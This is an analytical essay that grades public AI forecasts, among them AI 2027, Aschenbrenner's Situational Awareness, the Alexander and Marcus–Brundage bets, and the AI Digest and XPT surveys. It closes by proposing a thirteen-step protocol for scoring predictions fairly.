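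| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The builder added up the first three rows to get 27 of 53, or 51%. Excluding predictions that can't be tested yet raises the figure to 61%, and also excluding the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. The builder's total also counts early arrivals as successes, though an event that comes a year early misses the predicted date by as much as one that comes a year late.

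The builder wrote that most of the scenario's capability predictions were running behind. That is hard to reconcile with only four "behind" verdicts, and the builder later admitted the statement should have been more precise. Some of the risks came early. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws about a year before Agent-2 shows similar skill in the story.

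An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favourable and concluded that progress was "roughly one month behind the scenario". Readers pointed out that the predictions were due in August, only four months after the scenario was published, so a month's delay meant progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted. At that rate, the events predicted for January 2027 would happen about five months late.

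The check also used a more generous SWE-bench result than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, an 82% score from late September that a model achieved with extra computing power for parallel attempts. For computer use, it compared a prediction about one benchmark with results on a revised version. One older model scored 28% on the original and 36% on the revision, while another dropped from 38% to 31%, so it is unclear whether the revision was easier.

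Some critics thought these early predictions were too easy to count for much. One argued that even a hardened sceptic in April 2025 would not have expected the scenario to be much further off by that summer. Another, who doubts the scenario, said their expectations diverge from it only around the start of 2027, when Agent-2 takes over much of the research. If believers and doubters expected the same things of 2025 and 2026, accurate predictions for those years are not evidence for either side's view of 2027.

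A pace score can also understate missed deadlines. If ten predictions are due in a year and each comes true three months late, the hit rate is zero but the pace is 80%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so two predictions with paces of 0.5 and 1.5 average to a perfect 1. Stretching the schedule assumes that later events will be late by the same proportion, which one critic doubted. Another reader expected the scenario to fall further behind every year as the technology matured. The August figure suggests the opposite, but it is weak evidence because the method changed.

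### Was AI 2027 its authors' forecast?

The AI 2027 team has repeatedly said that the scenario was faster than their median, the date by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened. AI Futures Project says Lifland's median for an AI better than the best programmers was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, and the scenario has March 2027. One member of the team told a critic that the scenario was close to most of their modes, the years they each thought most likely, which were mostly 2027 or 2028. In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a post on how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

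Readers pointed out that a story made of the most likely next steps will usually be too fast. Suppose a project has six steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking eight. The most likely length for each step is three months, so the story takes 18 months. But the chance that all six steps go that quickly is under 5%, and the median for the whole project is 28 months. A step can save at most its planned length but can overrun by much more, so the delays outweigh the savings.

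A scorer who treats the scenario as the median forecast can get the direction of the error wrong. The scenario allows 23 months from publication to March 2027. Reaching the same point in 2030, Lifland's median, would take a steady pace of 33% to 40% of the scenario's speed. The measured pace of 65% is therefore slow for the scenario but fast for Lifland's median. The comparison is rough, because the authors expect progress to slow before AI research speeds it up again. It is fair to grade the scenario's details, as the authors do, but anyone grading their forecast of the date should use the medians.

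### Three gradings of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner did not grade his own essay, but at least three other people did. In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked its numbers against public data. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, March 2026) covered a much wider range of claims, but Claude did the analysis and Google's Gemini criticized it. Edison's scorecard of June 2026, also titled *Situational Awareness*, used Claude to help gather evidence and gave eight verdicts: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

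| Claim | Delisle, June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power and efficiency | Roughly on trend, with wide scatter | Efficiency ahead | On track |
| Investment | On trend or slightly ahead | Ahead | On track, exceeded |
| AI revenue | First checkpoint met, but the weakest measure | Behind | Behind, but no verdict |
| Open-source models fall away | Not graded | Missed | Wrong |
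| US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not graded | Government response behind, deadline not passed | Open |
| AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Plausible if supply limits ease | Unresolved, but more credible than six months earlier | Open |

Most of the differences come from scope and date. Delisle looked only at quantities, so the audit left out the essay's clearest error, which was about open-source models. Edison admitted to a similar selection effect, since concrete claims are the easiest to grade but the strategic ones may matter more.

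The agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks because Edison drew on the other two. Edison based the "on track" rating for computing power on Delisle's audit, which was a year old by then, and took one of the revenue figures from Harris.

Edison graded only one prediction "wrong", and that grade depends on how the prediction is read. Aschenbrenner expected open-source models to fade and secret methods to give the United States a lasting advantage. Edison estimated that the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading models. Aschenbrenner was right on the narrow reading that the very best models would stay proprietary. Edison used the broader reading because the essay's case for locking down the laboratories depends on it. A commenter agreed that the prediction was wrong, but not clearly so, because investors were still paying enormous sums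 for the proprietary lead.

### The $100 billion claim

The grade for Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast can depend heavily on the date chosen and how the forecast is interpreted. He started from about $2 billion a year in February 2024, assumed revenue would double every six months, and projected $10 billion by early 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026.

Delisle found that Microsoft had met the first checkpoint, with AI revenue running at $13 billion a year in January 2025. In March 2026 Harris compared the predicted $100 billion with a best figure of $60 billion and called revenue the "clearest miss". A commenter replied that $60 billion was within a factor of two and that it was not even April. Harris agreed that the rating seemed harsh and changed the wording.

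Edison wrote in June that revenue was behind on any accounting, and put Anthropic's at $19 billion to $20 billion a year. That figure was already out of date, because Fortune (2026) had reported nine days earlier that Anthropic reached $47 billion in May. With OpenAI at $25 billion or more, the two companies' combined revenue was at least $72 billion a year, not about $45 billion.

By late August the two had reached $105 billion combined, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, from the research organisation Epoch AI. They also cite an estimate for the whole generative AI industry. The verdict therefore depends on whose revenue counts:

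| Whose revenue | Annual rate | $100 billion by mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | $65 billion at the end of July | No |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $105 billion in August | Late by a month or two |
| Whole generative AI industry | About $175 billion in June | Yes |

The combined figure is a little high, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. Aschenbrenner's milestone was a single large technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI, so the first row is the closest to what he wrote. Anthropic was at about $81 billion on 31 October, still short of the milestone, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

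But his date for $100 billion does not quite follow from his trend. Doubling every six months from $2 billion in February 2024 gives $64 billion in August 2026 and does not reach $100 billion until about December. Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July was almost exactly on that trend. The forecast would therefore be graded wrong on its date but remarkably accurate on its growth rate.

Edison listed in advance what would change some of the verdicts. The verdict on open-source models would return to "open" if the models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. The forecast about AI researchers will count as wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028. Edison had not yet defined "meaningful" and asked readers to help do so before the deadline.

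## Bets and surveys that fix the questions in advance

People who bet against each other have to agree in advance on how the bet will be decided. In a survey, many people answer the same questions with the same deadline. In both cases, a scorer can't choose claims after seeing the results, but someone still has to write the questions and judge the answers.

### Five pictures by June 2025

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would soon learn compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a request correctly. OpenAI's new DALL-E 2 could draw most of the objects in a request but often mixed them up. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought the errors showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them might be as hard as building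 a complete artificial mind. Alexander thought slightly better models would fix most of the errors.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* gives Alexander's reasons for betting. Gary Marcus had published questions that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and Alexander put them to a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of the nine questions GPT-2 had failed, and he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on those GPT-3 had failed. This comparison has a selection effect because he used only questions that an older model had failed. Answers vary between attempts, so the older model might also have got some right on a second try. Alexander also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had simply fixed Marcus's examples.

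Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image model, chosen by Alexander, would generate ten pictures for each of five prompts. He would win if at least three of the prompts each produced a picture that was "correct in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

Requiring every detail to be right was strict, but the model had ten attempts. If it drew a scene correctly only 7% of the time, it would still have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

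### An early claim of victory

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won his bet. According to Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Google's Imagen passed three prompts and another Google model passed two, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none. Imagen did not draw people, so he asked for robots instead, and he accepted one as a farmer because it wore a little hat.

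Vitor could win only by waiting until June 2025, whereas Alexander could keep trying new models until one seemed to pass. That made a doubtful early pass weaker evidence than a clear one.

Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge each picture. Only the cat prompt clearly passed. The workers split five to five on the best llama picture, partly because the supposed bell looked like a globe. Surge AI also asked workers to guess the prompts from the pictures, which is a useful check because people who know what a picture should contain may see things that are not there. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Surge AI's staff called themselves AI optimists and expected models to pass soon, so their ruling went against the side they favoured.

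Alexander at first defended himself against Marcus's criticism, maintaining in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* that the pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough. After Surge AI's ratings came in, he withdrew his claim to have won, apologized to Vitor and added the episode to his public list of mistakes, according to *Open Thread 245*.

The table shows how the grades changed, with each column dated by when the model made the pictures.

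| Prompt | Imagen, 2022: Alexander | Imagen, 2022: Surge AI | DALL-E 3, January 2024: Surge AI | Imagen 3, December 2024: Alexander | GPT-4o, June 2025: Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
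| Digital art: child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert | Yes | Split | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected an earlier win. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (Metaculus, 2022) shows a 90% community forecast that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen of Surge AI in 2023. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024), Chen reported two passes for DALL-E 3 and none for Midjourney, so the forecast received a Brier score of 0.81. But two of the astronaut pictures came close, and accepting either would have reversed the result, so forecasters had to predict how strict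 Chen would be as well as how good the models would get.

A reader's post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Google's model four out of five. Looking back after the deadline, Alexander gave three to a set of pictures the model had made in December 2024. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he had let the bet run until the deadline. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o passed all five prompts on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the ball in one picture as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

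### What the pictures proved

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disputed what this proved. Alexander's post had described the bet as being about whether AI would "master" compositionality, a much larger claim than passing three prompts. The prompts had also been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them or on similar pictures. Marcus found new failures within minutes, including four in a row when he asked GPT-4o for a scene that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear.

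Marcus gave no evidence that any company had trained for the bet. He also reported that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2 at other prompts, and that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it. The improvement seems to have gone beyond the five prompts. But Alexander, too, found a more complicated scene that GPT-4o got wrong, so the model had not mastered the skill. Gwern could have removed the doubt about training by keeping sealed prompts until the deadline.

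### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made his own bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

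At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 ÷ 22,000). That is only a rough guide to what he believed, because both men promised to donate their money whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Brundage a 17% chance.

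A panel acceptable to both men will decide the outcome, with broad discretion and, if necessary, months to deliberate. The judges will assess whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has done it. The systems may be somewhat tailored to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

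The verdicts below are provisional estimates of how a fair judge might rule on the evidence of December 2026.

| Task, shortened | Level | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and invent nothing | Ordinary adult | Possibly |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably, including what it only implies | Ordinary adult | Probably |
| Write obituaries and short biographies up to New York Times standard, without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Possibly |
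| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Doubtful |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Possibly |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Doubtful |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Exceptional | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Exceptional | No |
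| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Exceptional | Arguable |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Exceptional | Probably |

Size is no longer the main obstacle in the bet's programming task, which requires reliability and no bugs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of certain software jobs that take a person years, if the results were easy to check. At 90% reliability, it forecast that AI would manage only jobs that take a person hours or days. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave AI an 80% chance of playing Pokémon or something similar as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, but learning almost any new game within hours is harder.

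The case for the science task comes from mathematics, where AI solved some of the most famous open problems in 2026. The judges would have to decide whether a proof is a scientific discovery, whether it shifted a paradigm and how much people helped. Computer-checked versions of such proofs also suggest that the last task is within reach. But Marcus and Brundage clarified that task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, and an AI must now convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas to pass.

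Marcus's count in September was "approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, and he was counting tasks that AI "has solved", a stricter standard than feasibility at a modest cost. But even if the judges accepted every task marked "probably", "possibly" or "arguable", Brundage would have only six tasks. If the books and screenplays still fall short at the end of 2027, he will need all eight of the others.

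### Were the terms too generous to Marcus?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), Scott Alexander complains that Brundage agreed to terms that were too easy on Marcus. Marcus's public statements sounded to Alexander like a claim that AI is mostly hype and does nothing like thinking, yet the bet's criteria include prize-winning books and discoveries. Alexander worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fall just short of a Pulitzer, and that Marcus could then claim to have beaten the optimists, even though most of them would have considered such progress extremely fast.

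Brundage can still win the bet if AI fails two of the tasks. But the tasks involving books and screenplays are likely to fail together, so Alexander's worry is reasonable, and AI's progress in 2026 has been much like what he described. If Marcus wins, the result will count against Brundage's forecast of more than 90%, but it will be weak evidence for anything Marcus has said about hype.

Brundage accepted these terms freely. The tasks come from challenges Marcus had published in 2023 and 2024, so he did not invent them to win this bet. The two men removed the physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and hardware is hard to predict.

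Many other proposed bets never happen. Marcus says he twice offered Elon Musk a $1 million bet on Musk's forecasts and got no reply. In August 2026, Musk posted his latest forecast, that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. If Musk is right, Brundage should win easily. A record of settled bets leaves out forecasts that people made confidently but would not bet on.

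### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, in most cases five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

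These were the results on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The starting scores changed during the survey because OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
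| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median forecast for SWE-bench was only seven points too high, but the actual gain over o3's score was little more than half the predicted gain. Some respondents answered before the survey's organizers updated the starting scores, so not everyone forecast from the same information.

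Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it put the best score at 66.3%. It later corrected the score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

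The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The right figure for December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the right starting figure, tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion.

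Respondents made the opposite error about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The group that expected it later was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

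### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a more varied group of 169 participants for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting contests. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was related to beliefs about long-term risks.

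Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. These 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them.

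AI progress surprised both superforecasters and experts. On average, superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred a 9.7% probability and experts had given them 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site with machine-written summaries.

Averaging probabilities only over advances that occurred favours whoever gave the highest ones. Someone who was certain of every possible advance would score 100%. A fair comparison must also include advances that people thought possible but that didn't happen. The low averages are still striking, since superforecasters have a reputation for avoiding this kind of overconfidence.

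### Who answers and who writes the questions

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, which mostly reach people who already follow AI. At most a tenth of respondents expected human-level AI after 2040, so the survey mainly compared forecasts from people who expected it soon or very soon. Its medians were accurate, but they provide little evidence of how committed sceptics would have done.

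The questions also reflected a point of view. About half concerned benchmarks related to AI research, because the survey was meant to track the kind of world described in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, which published that scenario, worked with AI Digest and Epoch AI on the analysis. Someone who thinks reliability is the main problem might have asked how often companies abandon AI projects or how many invented cases appear in court filings.

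Survey writers tend to prefer questions that a published number can answer, such as a benchmark score. Epoch AI suspects that respondents forecast benchmarks better than real-world effects partly because they had better data to extrapolate from. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. For example, RE-Bench gives quick, clear feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. OpenAI's risk ratings were also easy to look up, but the company decides when to raise them and can drop a category.

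A question's threshold matters as much as its topic. Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage's threshold of eight tasks by the end of 2027 a 17% chance, but on a related question they gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. The questions differ in more than the threshold, but someone could cite the first to support scepticism and the second to support optimism. One remedy is to ask about more than one threshold. *Hurtling through 2026* pairs an easier forecast with a harder one in each of five categories, with probabilities of about 80% and 20%. If these probabilities are well calibrated, about four of the easier forecasts and one of the harder ones should come true.

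### Why opponents agree about next year

In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that he declined because he expected the same. They disagreed about whether larger models would eventually overcome such failures. Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He also gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without any further major change of approach, but nobody can score that forecast until AGI exists.

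In the tournament, according to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and debate barely brought them closer. The two groups were equally accurate on 38 short-term questions, so those results do not show whose estimate for the rest of the century is better.

Two people who forecast benchmark scores perfectly may still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time of a tweet that Epoch AI cites, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to how much each trusts benchmarks as a sign of progress towards human-level AI. Erdil could therefore expect scores to rise as quickly as Lifland does and still expect most jobs to need people long afterwards.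 To distinguish their views, a survey would have to ask how much work AI will do without people by a year late enough for their answers to differ.

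## A fair scoring protocol for public predictions

In a bet or a survey, the questions are fixed before anyone knows the answers. Most public statements about AI come from essays, interviews and posts, and the people who made them never agreed to a test. A scorer can still treat them fairly by making each scoring decision before knowing whose score it will raise or lower.

The table lists thirteen steps in order. "Established" marks steps that people who score forecasts already take, though hardly anyone takes them all. "Proposal" marks steps that scorers of public statements have rarely or never tried.

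| Step | Error it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose speakers by a rule fixed beforehand | Picking people who are famous for a hit or a miss | Established |
| 2. Define the body of text and its dates | Searching until a bad quotation turns up | Established |
| 3. Extract every forward-looking claim, or draw a random sample | Scoring only the memorable claims | Established |
| 4. Split compound claims | Letting one wrong detail sink several right ones | Established, but rules differ |
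| 5. Write resolution criteria without looking at outcomes | Fitting the test to the result | Established for bets and surveys, a proposal for old statements |
| 6. Hide the speaker's name | Grading the person | Proposal |
| 7. Use graders from both camps and report their agreement | Mistaking one camp's reading for the only one | Agreement figures established, mixed panels a proposal |
| 8. Fix the grading date | Stopping when one side is ahead | Established |
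| 9. Translate verbal confidence into probability | Treating "may" and "will" alike | Partly established |
| 10. Compare with a baseline from the time | Rewarding easy predictions | Established on forecasting sites, rare for commentators |
| 11. Group repeated claims | Counting one success or error many times | Partly established |
| 12. Report unresolved and unfalsifiable claims | Rewarding people for being vague | Proposal |
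| 13. Publish everything, with a right of reply | Leaving mistakes where nobody can find them | Publication established, formal reply a proposal |

### A precedent from political commentary

In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), Donaldson, Doubleday and three fellow students at Hamilton College graded predictions that American columnists, politicians and officials had made around the 2008 elections. They started with a list of 56 people, made up of the most widely read columnists of left and right and everyone who had appeared at least five times on three Sunday talk shows. They drew 25 at random, but later added the columnist George Will because he was so prominent. A fixed selection rule should prevent such exceptions.

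The students reviewed 20 random columns by most of the columnists and every television appearance up to 20, which kept them from judging anyone on a few famous quotations. But they replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions, which removed the vaguest speakers. In a study of AI predictions, the same rule would exempt commentators who never give a date from scoring. It would be fairer to keep them in and publish a full breakdown of everyone's claims. A commentator with 12 claims right, 8 wrong, 10 still open and 10 untestable has a hit rate of 60%, but that rate covers only half of the claims.

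To find predictions, the students compiled a dictionary of predictive words and rated each from 1 (it will not happen) to 5 (it certainly will), with 3 for a hedge. Two students coded each speaker separately and then agreed on one list. They left out untestable claims, and also conditional predictions whose condition never came about. Each speaker's score was

score = 10 × (right − wrong) / total

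The economist Paul Krugman had the best score, 8.2, with 15 predictions right, one wrong and one hedged. Techdirt's *Can Pundits Actually Prognosticate?* (2011) expresses some doubt about the method because it seemed to involve some subjective analysis.

The students graded 472 predictions. Six of the 26 people did significantly better than a coin toss, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 did neither. Hamilton College's announcement gave the figures as nine, two and 14, which add up to only 25.

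The students concluded that commentators are no better than a coin flip, but their samples were too small to show that. Several commentators had made ten or fewer predictions. Someone who is right 70% of the time has only a 15% chance of doing statistically significantly better than a coin flip over ten predictions.

Their significance test also used the chance of getting exactly the observed number right, while the standard test uses the chance of getting that number or more. By their method, a commentator who got 150 out of 300 right would differ significantly from a coin, because exactly 150 heads come up only 4.6% of the time. The six successful commentators still pass the standard test. But if all 26 commentators were guessing, one or two would probably pass at the usual 5% threshold by luck. Dividing the threshold by 26 allows for this, and only Krugman then passes.

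A coin toss is a poor baseline because many predictions are much easier to get right. The students gave the columnist David Brooks credit for predicting during the financial crisis that the government would put economic oversight in place, though they called some of his hits "low-hanging fruit".

Repeated predictions also inflated some results. Hank Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, got 16 of 22 right, but many of his predictions expressed the same sentiment in different words. Coin flips would do that well only 2.6% of the time. If the 22 were really eleven predictions, each made twice, and eight of the eleven were right, coin flips would do as well 11% of the time, and his result would no longer be statistically significant. The students recorded which predictions were repeats, so they could have grouped them.

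Commentators on the left scored better than those on the right in a period when the Democrats won the presidency. The gap remained when the students left out predictions about the November election. The students were still reluctant to generalize, because events in one period can favor one side's outlook on many topics at once. This can also happen with AI predictions, so a scorer should choose several periods in advance to see whether a lead lasts.

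### Making a vague forecast testable

The Hamilton students could look up who won an election, but many forecasts about AI have no such obvious test. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. An essay by Dario Amodei gives examples of what they could do, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. AI has since proved famous open theorems, so a grader could already award a hit by using theorems as the test, but not by using novels.

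Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, turns the description into three tests of what AI could do almost without human help:

- carry out AI research and development at least as fast as people would
- do the scientific research that people can do remotely, at most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

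The forecast will be clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027".

This restatement is a great improvement, but it defines only a clear failure and leaves open what happens if AI passes the first test and fails the other two. A full set of criteria would also define a hit and a partial, for example by requiring all three tests for a hit and giving a partial for AI research alone. Someone must also judge what is "obvious", and the best evidence on the first test may be inside the AI companies. The restatement invited corrections from the people who made the forecast long before the deadline, which every scorer could do. Corrections at that stage can improve the test and are less likely to be excuses than those offered after the outcome.

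The restated forecast also needed a probability. Some of Anthropic's phrases, such as "we expect", sounded like more than 50%, and others, such as "could", sounded like perhaps 25% or more. The author settled on about 50% and gave a personal estimate of 6%. Under the Hamilton dictionary, "will emerge" would count as a certainty. If the forecast fails, its Brier score will be 0.25 at 50% and 1.00 at 100%, so the choice of conversion matters more than anything else in the grading. It is fairest to ask the speaker for a number. If the speaker doesn't answer, the scorer can publish a conversion table before grading starts and also show the result under a second table.

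One outcome will do little to show which of the two estimates is better. Someone who initially finds them equally credible should assign a 65% probability to the 6% estimate being right if the forecast fails, since 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.50) = 0.65, and 89% to the 50% estimate if the forecast comes true.

Redwood Research also proposed milestones so that people don't have to wait until 2027. It took them from the AI 2027 scenario and shortened the schedule to 60% of its length. In the resulting timeline, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and does virtually all research engineering by December. Anthropic never made these forecasts, so a missed milestone can make a reader more doubtful about the early 2027 prediction, but it should not be scored as a miss for Anthropic.

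Forecasts with several parts need a grading rule fixed in advance, as Kurzweil's long sentences did. Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*, notes that some of his team's forecasts join a technical change to a consequence. One is that AI agents will handle more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that advertising spending on agents will reach $5 billion. A scorer can grade each part separately to see what the forecaster understood, and also grade the whole, since that is what the forecaster published.

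The hardest part of scoring old statements is writing the criteria without knowing the outcome. One way is to give the statement and its date to someone who hasn't followed the subject and have them write the criteria. *Backtest*, a small trial of an AI forecasting system, instead used twenty questions about late 2025 and early 2026 written by someone who knew what had happened. The answer to sixteen was yes, so a forecast of 70% on every question would have had a Brier score of 0.17 without any knowledge of the subject. *Backtest* discloses both problems, so readers can discount the result.

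### Who should grade

The Hamilton students knew whose predictions they were grading, and so did Armstrong's volunteers and Luu. Hiding the names would be an easy improvement. One person could remove names and phrases that identify the speaker, then mix claims by sceptics and optimists in random order. Graders would still recognize well-known claims. Editing can also change a claim's meaning, so a second person should compare each edited claim with the original.

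Graders from both camps would catch readings that seem natural to only one camp. The nearest precedent is the bet between Marcus and Brundage, which will go to a panel that both men accept. The scorer could use two graders from each camp, accept a verdict if at least three agree, and list the other claims as disputed.

The graders should record their verdicts before discussing them, because a list settled by discussion hides how much they disagreed. A simple percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. Two graders who each mark 80% of claims as hits at random will agree 68% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, corrects for this:

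alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two graders agreed on 90% of claims, alpha would be about 1 − 0.10/0.32, or 0.69.

Language models can grade thousands of claims cheaply, as Goldblatt's dataset showed. *Beyond Benchmarks* measured how much they agree with each other. In 2026 five leading models from different companies judged 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform. The models could search the web and had to choose between true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false and false. Of the 997 claims with five usable verdicts, all five models agreed on 37% and at least three agreed on 89%. For 23% of claims, two verdicts were at least two steps apart, such as "true" and "mixed". Alpha was 0.77.

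The models agreed least on the middle verdicts. All five agreed in 54% of cases where most chose "true", but in only 5% of cases where most chose "mostly true". This is a serious weakness for scoring AI predictions, because so many disputed records depend on partly true verdicts. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since Google's Gemini rated 60% of the claims true and Perplexity's Sonar only 32%. The models' stated confidence did little to identify the difficult claims, because it was 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers.

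The claims covered health, history, politics and other subjects, and few were about technology. The researchers had no correct answers to check against, so they measured agreement rather than accuracy, and five models could all repeat the same mistake.

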